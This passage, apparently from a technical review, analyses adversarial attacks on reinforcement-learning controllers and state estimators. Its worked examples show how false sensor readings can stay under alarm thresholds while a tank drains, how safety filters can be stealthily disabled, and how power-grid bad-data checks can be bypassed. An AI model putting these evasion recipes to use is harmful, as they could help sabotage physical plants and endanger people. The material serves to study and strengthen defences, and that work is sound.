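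Without an attack, the defence reduced the original policy's reward by at most 9%, and in most cases by 3% or less. The detector classified at least 95% of normal steps correctly. Under attack, it missed very little but raised more false alarms. For the PPO hopper under the opposite attack, it missed practically no attacked readings and had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, so these figures imply that about three in ten alarms were false. Xiong and colleagues tuned C until the detector missed almost none of the attacks, and only then reduced false alarms. An operator who doesn't know what attack to expect can't tune C that way.

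The denoiser shrank the perturbations but didn't remove them. Under the opposite attack, its average error per reading was between 0.022 and 0.057, roughly 15% to 40% of the budget. Xiong and colleagues prove that the loss of reward is at most a constant times the denoiser's largest error over all permitted perturbations. Training reduces the average error on two kinds of attack, so it doesn't control that largest error.

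Compared with ATLA, the defended policies had a higher average reward over the four attacks in 6 of 10 cases and a higher worst-case reward in 5 of 10. These results are roughly even, but there is only one ATLA policy per robot, and most of the cases where the defence did better involved TD3 policies, which had higher rewards to begin with. Among the PPO policies, the defence had the better average on two of the five robots and the better worst case on one.

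The attackers' knowledge also differed. Those attacking the denoiser-defended policies knew the policy but not the denoiser, whereas an attacker who knows the ATLA policy knows the whole defence, because ATLA has no separate component.

### The adaptive test

Xiong and colleagues then repeated all 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack with attackers who knew about both networks. The reward fell in 16 combinations, stayed the same in one and rose in 23. The largest fall was 28%, for the TD3 Ant under the opposite attack. The largest rise was 63%, for the TD3 hopper under the same attack. Its reward rose from 2,219 to about 3,600, which is more than the same defended hopper earned with no attack.

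An attacker who knows about a defence can always use the same perturbation as one who doesn't, so a well-optimised adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as an unaware one. If the reward is higher under the adaptive attack in more than half the cases, the most likely explanation is that the optimisation failed to find the most damaging perturbations.

Two other explanations are possible. Rewards vary from run to run, and the defended PPO Walker2d earned 19% more under the Q-function attack than with no attack, so a change of 10% may mean very little. Also, the opposite attack maximises the change in the current action, which is only a stand-in for lost reward, so an attacker could change the action more without lowering the reward further. But this second explanation can't account for the rise in reward in 5 of 10 cases under the optimal attack, which is trained to reduce the reward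 directly.

The design of the adaptive attack gives further reason for doubt. The attack is designed to change the action that the policy takes on the denoiser's output without triggering the detector. These aims conflict, because if the detector isn't triggered, the policy receives the raw reading and the denoiser's output has no effect. At each step, a better attacker would find the most harmful perturbation that triggers the detector and passes through the denoiser, and also the most harmful one that stays below the detection threshold and reaches the policy directly. The attacker would then use whichever does more damage.

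The description of the attack is also inconsistent. In the main text, the attacker reduces the gap between the attacked reading and the detector's reconstruction of it, which is the right way to avoid the alarm. In the appendix's formulas, the attacker instead increases the gap between that reconstruction and the true reading. The attacked reading is within ε of the true one, so if the reconstruction is more than C + ε from the true reading, it must be more than C from the attacked reading, which triggers the alarm. If the experiments followed the appendix, part of the attack made detection more likely.

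Xiong and colleagues attribute the rises partly to the randomness of the two networks, which they regard as a natural barrier to attack. Each run draws a new code z, so a perturbation computed for one draw may not work on the next. In research on attacks against image classifiers, the standard way around such randomness is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker computes the gradient for many random draws and follows the average.

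Suppose the action responds to a reading with an average slope of 0.1, and the slope varies between random draws with a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker who estimates the slope from a single draw pushes the reading the wrong way 42% of the time. Averaging 100 draws cuts the standard deviation to 0.05 and the error rate to about 2%. Xiong and colleagues describe no averaging of this kind. Randomness increases the computation an attack needs, but testing with an attack that skips the averaging gives little evidence of how much protection remains.

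Even if the attacker could always pick the stronger of the aware and unaware versions, the comparison with ATLA would still be 6 and 5 out of 10 on the reported figures. The comparison therefore depends on whether a properly optimised attack would have done much more damage, which this experiment doesn't establish.

### Reconstruction by diffusion

Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, learn to remove random noise from data, which makes them natural candidates for a denoiser. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) used one to recover the states of simulated robots from perturbed readings.

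During training, the method takes a clean state s and adds noise to it:

s_k = √ā_k · s + √(1 − ā_k) · n

Here n is standard Gaussian noise, and ā_k is a number that falls from near 1 towards 0 as the noise level k rises. The network receives s_k and learns to predict n. Given a prediction n̂, one can solve the equation for the clean state:

ŝ = [ s_k − √(1 − ā_k) · n̂ ] / √ā_k

With ā_k = 0.9, a clean value of 1 and noise of 0.5 give s_k = 1.107. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the formula returns exactly 1. If it predicts 0.4, the result is 1.033. In use, DMBP removes the noise over several small steps and re-estimates the remaining noise after each one.

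Unlike an image generator, which starts from pure noise, DMBP starts from the received reading, which it scales by √ā_k and treats as a state at noise level k. The network also receives the last action and its own earlier estimates, so it can do more than smooth the readings. It can learn how the robot usually moves after a given action, which gives it an approximate plant model without anyone writing down the equations. Denoising involves random draws, so Yang and Xu run it 50 times in parallel at each step and give the policy the average.

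When the network is fed its own estimates, errors can build up, as they can in a Kalman filter. If training used only true past states, the network would never learn to handle slightly wrong ones. Yang and Xu therefore train it over several consecutive steps, giving it true past states for the first step and its own reconstructions for the rest. The loss is the sum of the errors over all the steps.

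The same network can fill in readings from missing sensors. At each denoising step, the method keeps the values from the working sensors and takes the others from the network. This would suit a defence that can identify the compromised sensor and switch it off, as Andersson and Dán's method does with a Kalman filter.

Yang and Xu report large gains in robustness on standard benchmarks, under both random noise and attacks. A later test by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, supports this for attacks that do not account for the denoiser. They put DMBP in front of a PPO policy in a simulated highway task. Without DMBP, an attack that changed the policy's actions as much as possible cut the reward from 23.3 to 2.7. With DMBP, the reward under the same attack was 16.8. The reward with DMBP and no attack was 22.5, so the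 denoiser reduced normal performance very little.

Choosing k is difficult in practice. Treating a reading as a state at noise level k assumes that the perturbation has a standard deviation of √((1 − ā_k)/ā_k), which is 0.33 in the example above. The setting plays the same role as the sensor variance R in a Kalman filter. If k is too low, much of the perturbation gets through, and if it is too high, the denoiser relies on its own predictions and discounts accurate readings. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), users have to set k by hand for each size and type of noise. The paper reports the best of a range of settings tried for DMBP at test time. A defender can't choose k this way, because they don't know the size of the perturbation in advance.

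The same paper tested DMBP on readings with constant offsets. Applied directly, DMBP relied on knowing the true initial state and performed poorly, so the paper estimated the offset with a separate forecasting model and subtracted it before denoising. The tank suggests why offsets are hard. A denoiser trained on Gaussian noise can at best match the Kalman filter there, and that filter eventually lets a constant bias through in full.

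DMBP also depends on clean recordings. *ADG* (2025) points out that DMBP handles perturbations only during operation and assumes the training data is uncorrupted. If an attacker had already been altering a sensor for months when the engineer collected the recordings, the denoiser would have learned to treat the altered readings as normal.

### Denoising images

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, applied diffusion to policies that play Atari games from screen images. Their method, DP-DQN, trains a diffusion model on images from normal play. When a possibly attacked image arrives, the method adds a little noise, then removes noise over several steps. Repeating this gives several candidate images. The policy evaluates each action on all the candidates and takes the action whose worst value is highest. Unlike DMBP, DP-DQN's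 diffusion model doesn't use the history.

In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the strongest attack at the largest budget reduced the scores of policies trained for robustness to between −20 and −21, while DP-DQN still scored 19.3. DP-DQN used the same policy at every budget, although Sun and Zheng had trained that policy against perturbations only a fifteenth as large as the largest budget allowed. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored about 29 under the same attack, compared with 0 for an undefended policy. Without an attack, DP-DQN scored 28.8 in Freeway and a faster version scored 31.2, both below the undefended policy's 34.

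DP-DQN retrains the policy to be cautious, so it gives up one advantage of a denoiser, being able to use an existing policy without retraining it. But an additional test shows that most of the protection in Pong came from the denoiser. Under the strongest attack, the diffusion model with an ordinary policy scored 18.8, while cautious action selection without the diffusion model scored −21.

Diffusion is slow, however, because the network has to run several times for each reading. Sun and Zheng list this as a limitation, and their faster version uses a second network that compresses many denoising steps into a few. Sun, Liu and colleagues, who used diffusion to generate attacks, report times for a workstation with a high-end graphics card. A conventional diffusion model needed about 5 seconds per image, and a newer design with five steps needed about 0.2 seconds. By comparison, the policy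 in the towing-tank experiment acted every 0.1 seconds, and the simulated cart-pole of Andersson and Dán took a step every 5 milliseconds. A denoiser for a dozen sensor readings could use a far smaller network than one for images, so it might be fast enough, but an engineer would have to measure this for each plant.

### Simpler transformations

Some defences change the input in a fixed way, without trying to work out what the attacker did. Luu and colleagues proposed input transformations for reinforcement-learning policies in 2024. The simplest example is rounding. If the tank's controller rounds each level to the nearest 5 cm, an attacker who can shift the reading by up to 0.2 cm can change the rounded value only when the level is within 0.2 cm of a rounding boundary, which is 8% of the possible levels. An attacker who can shift the reading by up to 2 cm can change the rounded value at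 80% of levels, and each success moves the policy's input by 5 cm. Rounding therefore helps against perturbations that are small compared with the precision the policy needs, and makes things worse against larger ones.

A 2025 proposal combined an autoencoder with added random noise and principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which normal data vary most. In the tank with 50 thermometers, normal readings rise and fall together, so PCA would keep little more than their average. Like the filter that models the single temperature, it would remove a mixed pattern of changes but not a uniform rise. Combining several transformations may force an attacker to get past all of them at once, but a uniform rise that looks like ordinary warming gets past both PCA and the autoencoder, and the added noise averages out over time.

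### False images that fit the history

The 2025 paper by Sun, Liu and colleagues is the strongest response so far from research on attacks. It starts from the fact that the diffusion defences had been tested only against attacks that add faint noise to each pixel. The largest change allowed to any pixel in these tests was 15/255, about 6% of the brightness range. That is too little to erase the ball in Pong or draw it somewhere else, so the attacked image still contains the correct information and a good denoiser can recover it.

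The SHIFT attack does not limit how much the pixels can change. It generates a new image that is plausible in the game but false, such as an empty crossing when a pedestrian is on it. The attacker trains a diffusion model on normal play to produce the next image from the preceding images and actions. During the attack, each denoising step also pushes the image toward one that would make the policy choose an action with low value in the true state. To keep the image realistic, each step also lowers the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on normal images.

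SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O builds each false image on the true history, so most of the scene stays correct but an object may vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I builds each false image on the false images already shown, so the policy receives a smooth and consistent sequence that drifts further from reality. For example, the sequence may show that the car has already passed the crossing when it has not.

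The table gives the rewards when the attacker steered the image at every step.

| Task | Undefended, no attack | DP-DQN, SHIFT-O | DP-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −116.4 | −303.0 | −184.8 | −302.0 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

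Sun and colleagues claim that SHIFT lowers rewards by more than 50%, which holds in most of these cases but not all. In Freeway, SHIFT-O lowered DMBP's reward by 35% and SHIFT-I lowered it by 44%. The comparison with an undefended policy also overstates the effect on DP-DQN, which scored lower than that policy in Freeway even with no attack. Still, DP-DQN scored about 29 in Freeway under the noise attacks and 10.6 under SHIFT-I.

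Most of the alarms also missed the false images. A CUSUM test on the change between successive images, the same kind of running score that Urbina and colleagues studied for sensors, caught the noise attacks at the larger budget but neither version of SHIFT. A detector for images made by diffusion models recognised at least 95% of ordinary diffusion images but less than 5% of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues did not test the defence of Xiong and colleagues. Its detector relies on reconstruction error, which SHIFT explicitly reduces, so it might well fail too, although its memory of earlier readings could help against the abrupt changes in SHIFT-O.

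SHIFT assumes a powerful attacker who sees the true state at every step, knows the policy and its defences, and can replace the whole image between two actions. SHIFT-I is also fragile because even one true image that reaches the policy before the damage is done will obviously differ from the false sequence.

### From images to a few sensors

Diffusion succeeds in image tasks largely because a random change to an image rarely produces another valid one. The images in these experiments had 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 values, and the game can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Faint noise almost always takes an image outside that set, and the denoiser can bring it back. The tank, however, has only one reading, and every level between empty and full is valid, so a false level is as plausible as the true one.

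Sun and Zheng found a similar difference in their own work. Besides the Atari games, they tested a small navigation task with continuous coordinates, in which most perturbed states were still valid. For this task they used a different method, BP-DQN, which relies on history. In its exact form, BP-DQN keeps a set of states the plant could be in. At each step it computes which states the plant could have reached from that set and discards those further than ε from the new reading.

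The tank shows when past readings help. Suppose the true level starts at 50 cm, the attacker can shift each reading by up to 2 cm, the policy adds no water, and leaks or inflows change the level by at most 0.2 cm per step. A first reading of 52 cm means that the level is between 50 and 54 cm. If the attacker then reports 48 cm, the level must be between 46 and 50 cm. Together, the two readings narrow the range to between 49.8 and 50 cm, which reveals the true level to within 0.2 cm. If the attacker keeps reporting 52 cm instead, the range stays at 50 to 54 cm and the earlier readings don't narrow it.

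For larger problems, BP-DQN approximates the set of possible states with a recurrent network. Under an attack with the larger budget, that network in front of an ordinary policy earned 45.7 on average, with enormous variation between runs. Combined with a policy that chose actions for the worst state in the set, it earned 176. The policy had to change as well, whereas in Pong the denoiser had provided almost all the protection by itself. Sun and Zheng leave open whether an attacker could manipulate the set.

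A learned denoiser has the same limit as the filter in the tank, however much training data it gets. Readings that are 2 cm too high look exactly like accurate readings of a fuller tank. A denoiser that works from readings and actions must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 1 cm in at least one of them.

A denoiser may appear to beat this limit if it was trained on data from a tank whose policy always kept the level near 50 cm. It would then shift a reading of 52 cm towards 50 cm, which reduces the effect of the bias. But it would do the same when a burst pipe had really raised the level to 52 cm, and the policy would be slow to respond. A test that includes attacks but no real disturbances would give this denoiser a good score.

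The robots that Xiong and colleagues study fall between the two extremes. Their joints and bodies move together, so their 17 or 376 readings contain a good deal of redundancy that a network can learn to use. A learned denoiser probably improves most on a hand-built filter in cases like these. The size of the improvement depends more on how many independent relations tie the readings together than on how many readings there are.

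The idea behind SHIFT carries over to sensors more easily than the defences do. An attacker needs a diffusion model and a fast graphics card to invent a consistent sequence of images, but for the tank they only have to add 2 cm to every reading. They can build up that offset in 20 steps of 0.1 cm to avoid a sudden jump at the start.

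## The case that attackers will aim at the estimator

A constant 2 cm offset leaves the tank 2 cm too low, which may not matter much. But the 2 cm limit comes from the budget ε, which is only an assumption about the attacker. Someone who controls the link between the level sensor and the filter can report any number, constrained only by the alarm on the innovation. Such an attacker has little reason to study the neural network, because the policy acts on whatever level the estimator supplies. If the attacker moves the estimate slowly enough to avoid the alarm, even a perfectly trained policy will drain the tank.

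### How the filter loses its correction

In normal operation, an error in the tank's estimate shrinks by a fifth at each step because the innovation contains that error. If the estimate is 1 cm too high, the next reading tends to be 1 cm below the prediction.

An attacker who knows the estimate can break this connection. Stafström and colleagues consider one who replaces each reading with the observer's predicted reading plus a value of the attacker's choice. That value then becomes the innovation, and the alarm stays silent as long as its size does not exceed the threshold ν. When the state is a single number, the prediction carries over a times the old error, and the filter adds K times the chosen innovation r(t):

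error(t) = a·error(t−1) + K·r(t), with |r(t)| ≤ ν

With a perturbation of fixed size, the old error was multiplied by a(1−K). Now it is multiplied by a alone, because the true level no longer affects r(t). The filter still computes a correction at every step, but the correction contains no information about the plant.

Stafström and colleagues derive the general result in continuous time. They use A for how the state evolves by itself and C for which parts of it the sensors measure, where the Kalman filter's equations use F and H. The error normally follows A − KC, and the engineer chooses the gain K so that errors die away even if the plant is unstable. Under the attack, the error follows A alone, so if the plant is unstable, the attacker can make the error grow without bound, whatever the gain.

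This holds even when the policy controls the plant well, because the policy's actions cancel out of the estimation error. A pole that a policy keeps upright still counts as an unstable plant here, because the policy balances it using the estimate.

### Sixty steps in the tank

The tank's innovation normally has a standard deviation of 1.12 cm. Suppose the engineer sets the alarm threshold at three standard deviations, or 3.35 cm, which gives a false alarm about once in 370 steps. An attacker who holds the innovation at the threshold adds 0.2 × 3.35 = 0.67 cm to the error at every step. Nothing reduces the error between steps, so it reaches 40 cm after 60 steps.

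The simple policy adds half the gap between 50 cm and the level it receives. The estimate settles at 51.3 cm. At that estimate, the policy drains 0.67 cm per step, and the next false innovation adds the same amount back to the estimate. The policy therefore receives a level within 1.5 cm of its target throughout and issues small, sensible commands. After 60 steps the true level is about 11 cm, give or take 2 cm for leaks and inflows that the filter no longer corrects. The tank runs dry about 17 steps later.

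Adversarial training would not have helped, because the attack doesn't exploit a weakness in the network. A level of 51.3 cm is an ordinary input, and draining a little water is the right response to it. Tests with a fixed budget would also miss the attack, because by the 60th step the false reading is 43 cm above the true level, far outside a budget of 2 cm.

How large the error becomes depends heavily on the plant. The table gives the error in centimetres for three values of a. The engineer has retuned Q for each plant to keep K at 0.2 and the alarm threshold at 3.35 cm.

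| Steps under attack | a = 0.9 | a = 1 (tank) | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 6.4 | 20.1 | 44.6 |
| 60 | 6.7 | 40.2 | 237 |

With a = 0.9, the error loses a tenth of its size at each step, and it stops growing at 6.7 cm, where that tenth equals the 0.67 cm the attacker adds. A self-correcting plant therefore limits the damage, but the attack can still produce an error 15 times the filter's typical 0.45 cm.

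With a = 1.05, any existing error keeps growing even if the attacker only sends false readings that exactly match the prediction. The innovation is then zero, so no alarm based on it will go off.

### What the estimator adds to the problem

The tank would drain at the same 0.67 cm per step if the policy read the sensor directly and the filter ran alongside it only to operate the alarm. The attacker would still have to keep each reading within 3.35 cm of the filter's prediction, so putting the filter in front of the policy is not the cause. With no filter and no alarm, the attacker could report an overfull tank, and the policy would drain it as fast as the outlet allowed.

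The estimator also adds memory, so an error can outlast the attack. A policy that reads the sensor directly has the correct level as soon as genuine readings return. The estimate is still 40 cm too high at that point, and the first genuine reading triggers the alarm. If the filter runs as usual, its error falls below 1 cm in 17 steps. But if the plant responds to alarms by ignoring its sensors and relying on predictions, the 40 cm error will remain. An attacker who knew of this fallback might want the alarm to go off then. A filter that lowers its gain for outliers, like those Andersson and Dán tested, may also discount the genuine readings because they are far from its estimate.

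### Alarms with a longer memory

An innovation of 3.35 cm for 60 steps in a row is extremely unlikely to be noise, and a stateful test would catch it quickly. To avoid detection by the CUSUM test with an allowance of 1 cm, the attacker must keep the innovation at about 1 cm. The estimate then drifts by 0.2 cm per step and takes 200 steps to be off by 40 cm.

A stricter test would add up the signed innovations since the attack began and raise an alarm if the total exceeded three standard deviations of the sum expected from noise alone. The innovations are normally independent, so after T steps their sum has a standard deviation of 1.12√T cm. In the tank, the error that the attacker causes is K times this sum, so it can't exceed 0.67√T cm without an alarm. That allows 5.2 cm after 60 steps, and 40 cm only after about 3,600. A real defender would do somewhat worse, because they don't know when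 the attack began. Even this test only slows the attacker down, because the alarm threshold keeps rising with T.

These limits all depend on which test the defender uses. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) uses a measure intended to avoid that dependence by placing no restriction on the test.

The drifting tank also leaves evidence outside the innovation. In its log, the policy drains water at every step while the estimated level stays the same, as if water were flowing in. An operator who knows that the inlet is shut would find this odd, but a filter whose model includes an unknown inflow would probably attribute the steady level to real inflow.

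### Why a threshold without false alarms favours the attacker

Stafström and colleagues assume that disturbances never exceed a known size. An engineer can then calculate the largest estimation error and the largest innovation that disturbances can cause in normal operation. Setting ν to that largest innovation means that the alarm never goes off without an attack. (With Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, no threshold achieves this.)

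This threshold permits every innovation that can occur naturally, so an attacker who leaves the readings alone triggers no alarm. The worst error under attack is therefore at least as large as the worst error in normal operation.

The guaranteed bound on estimation error is usually larger under attack than in normal operation. A disturbance that causes an error normally also affects the readings, which lets the observer correct for it. The attacker removes that correction and can apply the largest permitted innovation in whichever direction does the most damage. The two bounds are equal only if the disturbance that causes the largest error also causes the largest innovation, which Stafström and colleagues regard as unnatural. They conclude that an engineer who wants the normal error bound to hold under attack will generally have to accept some false alarms.

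In their example, the plant is stable and has two state variables, each with its own sensor, and disturbances change each variable by at most 0.5. With a Kalman filter, the error stays below 1.22 when there is no attack, but the bound rises to 19.37 under attack. The attacker's innovations account for 14.4 of this, and ordinary disturbances that the filter no longer corrects account for the other 5.0. Because 5.0 exceeds 1.22, lowering the threshold can't restore the normal bound in this system.

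A bound can exaggerate the danger if no attack can reach it, so Stafström and colleagues compared their bound with the largest achievable error in 1,000 randomly generated stable systems. Each system used the observer they had designed to limit attacks, not a Kalman filter. The bound was at most 7% too high in nine out of ten systems and never more than 44% too high. But reaching the largest achievable error requires the worst possible disturbances, which the attacker doesn't control.

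### Disabling a safety filter

Engineers who don't trust a learned policy can add a safety filter between the policy and the actuators. If a command would take the plant out of a set of safe states, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that would not. This works with any policy. But the filter needs the current state, and if it uses the same estimate as the policy, a false estimate affects both.

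Stafström and colleagues simulated this with their two-number plant. The controller's preferred command would have taken the plant to an unsafe state, and the safety filter allowed for an estimation error of 1.22, the normal bound. The plant stayed safe without an attack. Under attack, the estimate stayed well inside the safe set while the true state reached the point the filter was supposed to keep it from. The disturbances were random, so the attack did not need worst-case disturbances to succeed. Allowing for an error of 19.37 kept the plant safe under the same attack, but such a wide margin makes the filter intervene much earlier, even when nobody is attacking.

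The attacker in that simulation knew the plant. The attacker in *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) starts without knowing the plant's dynamics, the safe set or the observer gain, and learns a substitute for each from recorded data. In the paper's demonstration, an inverted pendulum under attack left the safe set despite a safety filter meant to keep it inside.

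A test on one pendulum shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed on a larger plant. The attacker also needs a good deal of access, because they must be able to read and alter the measurements and observe both the commands and the observer's predicted readings. Arnström and Teixeira point out that anyone who can intercept the innovation on its way to the alarm can obtain those predictions.

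### Power grids came first

Research on this kind of attack began with a power-grid estimator that uses only current readings. The grid's control centre collects readings from hundreds of meters and uses weighted least squares to estimate the state of the network, such as the voltage angles at its nodes. Operators use this estimate to decide, for example, whether to increase a generator's output. To find faulty meters, the control centre compares the readings z with the values Hx̂ implied by the estimated state, and suspects bad data if the difference exceeds a threshold.

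Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this check has a blind spot. Suppose the attacker changes the readings by exactly the amount Hc that a real change c in the state would cause. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the difference becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before the attack. If the original readings passed the check, so do the false ones, however large c is. Power engineers had already developed methods for several bad readings that support one another, but Liu and his co-authors pointed out that these methods start with the same check.

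A tank with two level sensors works the same way. If an attacker raises both readings by 5 cm, they agree as well as before, and an estimator that uses only the current readings has nothing else to compare them with. A Kalman filter would also compare them with its prediction, so the attacker has to move its estimate gradually.

In simulations of a standard 300-node grid with 1,122 meters, changing the estimate of one chosen state variable by a specific amount usually required altering only 10 meters. The simulations used a linear approximation of power flow, so they don't establish that an estimator using the full nonlinear equations would fail to detect the same false readings.

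Mo and Sinopoli (2010) extended the idea to feedback loops with a Kalman filter, a linear controller and an alarm in *False data injection attacks in control systems*. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker who controls some of the sensors to destabilise the system without detection. Their web page notes that the published proof of one theorem is wrong, though the theorem holds, and links to a corrected sketch. Their later paper, *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks*, calculates how far such an attacker, including one who can inject commands as well as false readings, can push a system.

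*Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2020) summarises later work on Kalman filters, which established that the estimation error can grow without bound only if the plant is unstable and the attacker controls the sensors that would otherwise expose the growing error. The tank is on the borderline between stable and unstable, so its error grows steadily instead of exponentially.

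A plant's stability offers less protection with some other estimators. Khazraei and Pajic studied one that takes short batches of readings and looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain them. If an attacker can compromise any number of sensors, the estimator's error can grow without bound over time even when the plant is not unstable. The estimator was designed to resist attacks, but its guarantees assume that the attacker controls only a limited number of sensors.

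### How demanding the attack is

Defenders reply that the theory assumes attackers already have knowledge and access that are hard to get. Liu and his co-authors concede that their attack poses "strong requirements for the attackers", who must know the grid's configuration and alter meter readings before the control centre uses them. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), Anand, Nguyen and colleagues say that most of the literature assumes both the attacker and the operator know the plant perfectly. They call this setup "far from reality" but defend it as a way to calculate the worst case.

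The number of sensors matters most. Anand and colleagues give the example of a motor that reports both speed and torque. Because the two are linked, falsifying only the speed produces a combination the motor can't reach, so an attacker has to falsify the torque as well. They treat the number of components an attacker must compromise as a rough guide to how likely the attack is. This number can change abruptly when the plant changes, for instance when a small local network disconnects from a larger grid.

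Adding a second level sensor to the tank limits the error an attacker can cause by controlling only one. With two identical sensors, each has a gain of 0.135 and a threshold of about 3.3 cm. If the attacker holds one sensor's innovation at the threshold, the other sensor keeps correcting the estimate, and the error levels off at about 3.3 cm instead of growing without limit. Even that error would set off the second sensor's alarm at about half of all steps, so a stealthy attacker would have to keep the error much smaller.

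Khazraei and Pajic argue that attackers commonly have access to the network that carries the readings, so defenders cannot justify assuming that some sensors' readings remain untampered with. The difficulty of the attack may therefore depend more on how the sensors are wired than on how many there are.

Lack of knowledge seems to slow an attacker more than it stops them. Suppose the attacker knows the tank's estimate only to within 1 cm. To be safe, they must aim for an innovation of 2.35 cm instead of 3.35 cm, so the drift falls from 0.67 to 0.47 cm per step. After 60 steps the error is still 28 cm. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) cites experiments on power-system control software in which attacks based on limited knowledge of the model remained stealthy.

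According to Anand and colleagues, an operator with an accurate model can easily detect an attack designed around a slightly wrong one, but an operator whose own model is poor may attribute the discrepancy to modelling error. A poor model can also speed up the attack. If an engineer who doubts the tank's model raises Q to 1, for a gain of 0.62, the three-deviation threshold rises to 4.85 cm and the stealthy drift becomes 3 cm per step. The attacker then needs 14 steps instead of 60 to cause an error of 40 cm.

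Sixty steps take an hour if the tank's controller acts once a minute, but only 0.3 seconds in the cart-pole simulation, where each step lasts 5 milliseconds. The attacker also needs uninterrupted control of the readings. Khazraei and Pajic describe an earlier result that a Kalman filter's error can't grow without bound if the sensors at least occasionally send messages that the attacker can't forge. Suppose every 20th reading from the tank is genuine. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to bring the error back below about 3.35 cm before each genuine reading arrives, so the error can never exceed about 9 cm if we ignore noise.

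Satellite navigation could be an easier target than a wired sensor, because the signals arrive by radio and the attacker doesn't have to break into the vehicle's network. A vehicle's accelerometer offers little protection against a slow GPS drift, because its small errors build up. An undetected error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 18 m after a minute (½ × 0.01 × 60²). A filter that allows for errors of this size has little basis for rejecting a GPS position that drifts by the same amount. Comparing camera or laser scanner data with a map would be a better check. Trials of false GPS signals against vehicles with such sensors would be a better guide than the linear models to how difficult these attacks are.

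Real attacks on industrial plants offer only limited evidence that attackers will aim at the estimator. Khazraei and Pajic name Stuxnet and the attack on the Ukrainian power grid as the incidents that drew attention to the subject. Attackers got inside the control systems in both cases, but neither attack worked by slowly shifting a state estimate. Attackers with that much access may prefer to send false commands directly, which takes less planning than deceiving an estimator.

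## The case for letting the policy work on raw readings

A policy that receives only the filter's estimate doesn't have the prediction and reading that produced it. In the tank, an estimate of 51.4 cm could come from a prediction of 51.0 cm and a reading of 53.0 cm, or from a prediction and a reading that are both 51.4 cm. A cautious policy might otherwise treat these cases differently, but the filter gives it the same number for both.

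The filter also depends on its model. Suppose the pump delivers 10% less water than the policy commands. While the policy fills the tank at a commanded 1 cm per step, the filter overpredicts by 0.1 cm each time, and its estimate settles 0.4 cm too high. A policy trained on raw readings from the real tank would learn how fast the level actually rises. (If it trained in a simulation with the same mistaken pump, it would have the same problem as the filter.)

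The alternative is to drop the separate estimator, give the policy a memory of past readings and actions, and train it to withstand false readings. The policy can then learn whatever filtering the task needs, and an attacker has one fewer component to attack.

### Control without a reconstructed state

Some plants are much easier to control than to estimate. In *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020) simulated flow past a cylinder at 25,200 points. Two jets on the cylinder blew and sucked fluid to calm the wake, and the policy set them directly from pressure sensors downstream. The policy reduced drag by 18.4%, and a version with only five sensors performed about as well. Five pressure readings are far too few to give the whole flow directly, but Paris and colleagues point out that control may need only partial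 knowledge of a few relevant hidden variables.

The policy also worked with negligible loss of performance at signal-to-noise ratios as low as 0.2, where the noise is much stronger than the signal. This suggests that a learned policy does not always need a filter for noisy sensors, although the towing-tank policy failed to learn without one. The result is weak evidence about performance under attack, because random errors at several sensors partly cancel, whereas an attacker can choose errors that do not.

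The best-known demonstration on real hardware is the tokamak controller that Degrave and colleagues published in 2022. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and its controller conventionally reconstructs the plasma's position and shape before choosing the coil voltages. Their policy chose the voltages directly from magnetic measurements. The policy was trained in a simulator, so the design still relied on a plasma model, though for training and not in the control loop. The experiment showed that a fast, unstable plant can be controlled without a separate estimator, but it did not involve an attacker.

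### A decision problem with false readings

The state-adversarial decision problem of Zhang and colleagues makes the attacker part of the mathematics. It starts from an ordinary decision problem, with states, actions, rewards R, a discount factor γ and probabilities p for the next state. It then adds a set B(s) of readings that the attacker may report when the true state is s. The value of a policy π under the strongest attack satisfies

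V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The false reading ŝ directly affects only the policy's choice of action a. For a fixed policy, applying this equation repeatedly converges to the policy's value under the strongest attack.

Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary decision problem always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any other in every state. In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker can reduce the reward of such a policy to zero by misreporting the states, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward. They also prove that in some problems no memoryless policy, deterministic or random, is best in every state.

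In the tank, this conflict arises because, with a budget of 2 cm, a reading of 50 cm could come from any level between 48 and 52 cm. A memoryless policy has to respond the same way across that range, even though adding water helps at 48 cm and makes things worse at 52 cm. Past readings can sometimes separate these cases, as in the earlier example, where two readings were enough to determine the level to within 0.2 cm.

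The theorem covers only memoryless policies, so the claim that memory would help is a further inference. That inference supports an estimator as much as a policy with its own memory, because the filter's estimate also summarises past readings. If the linear model is correct and the noise is Gaussian, the estimate and its variance contain all the information in those readings about the current state. An attack breaks these assumptions, and a policy with its own memory could then use patterns that the estimate has averaged away.

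Neither kind of memory helps against a constant offset in the tank's only sensor.

### Penalising changes in the action

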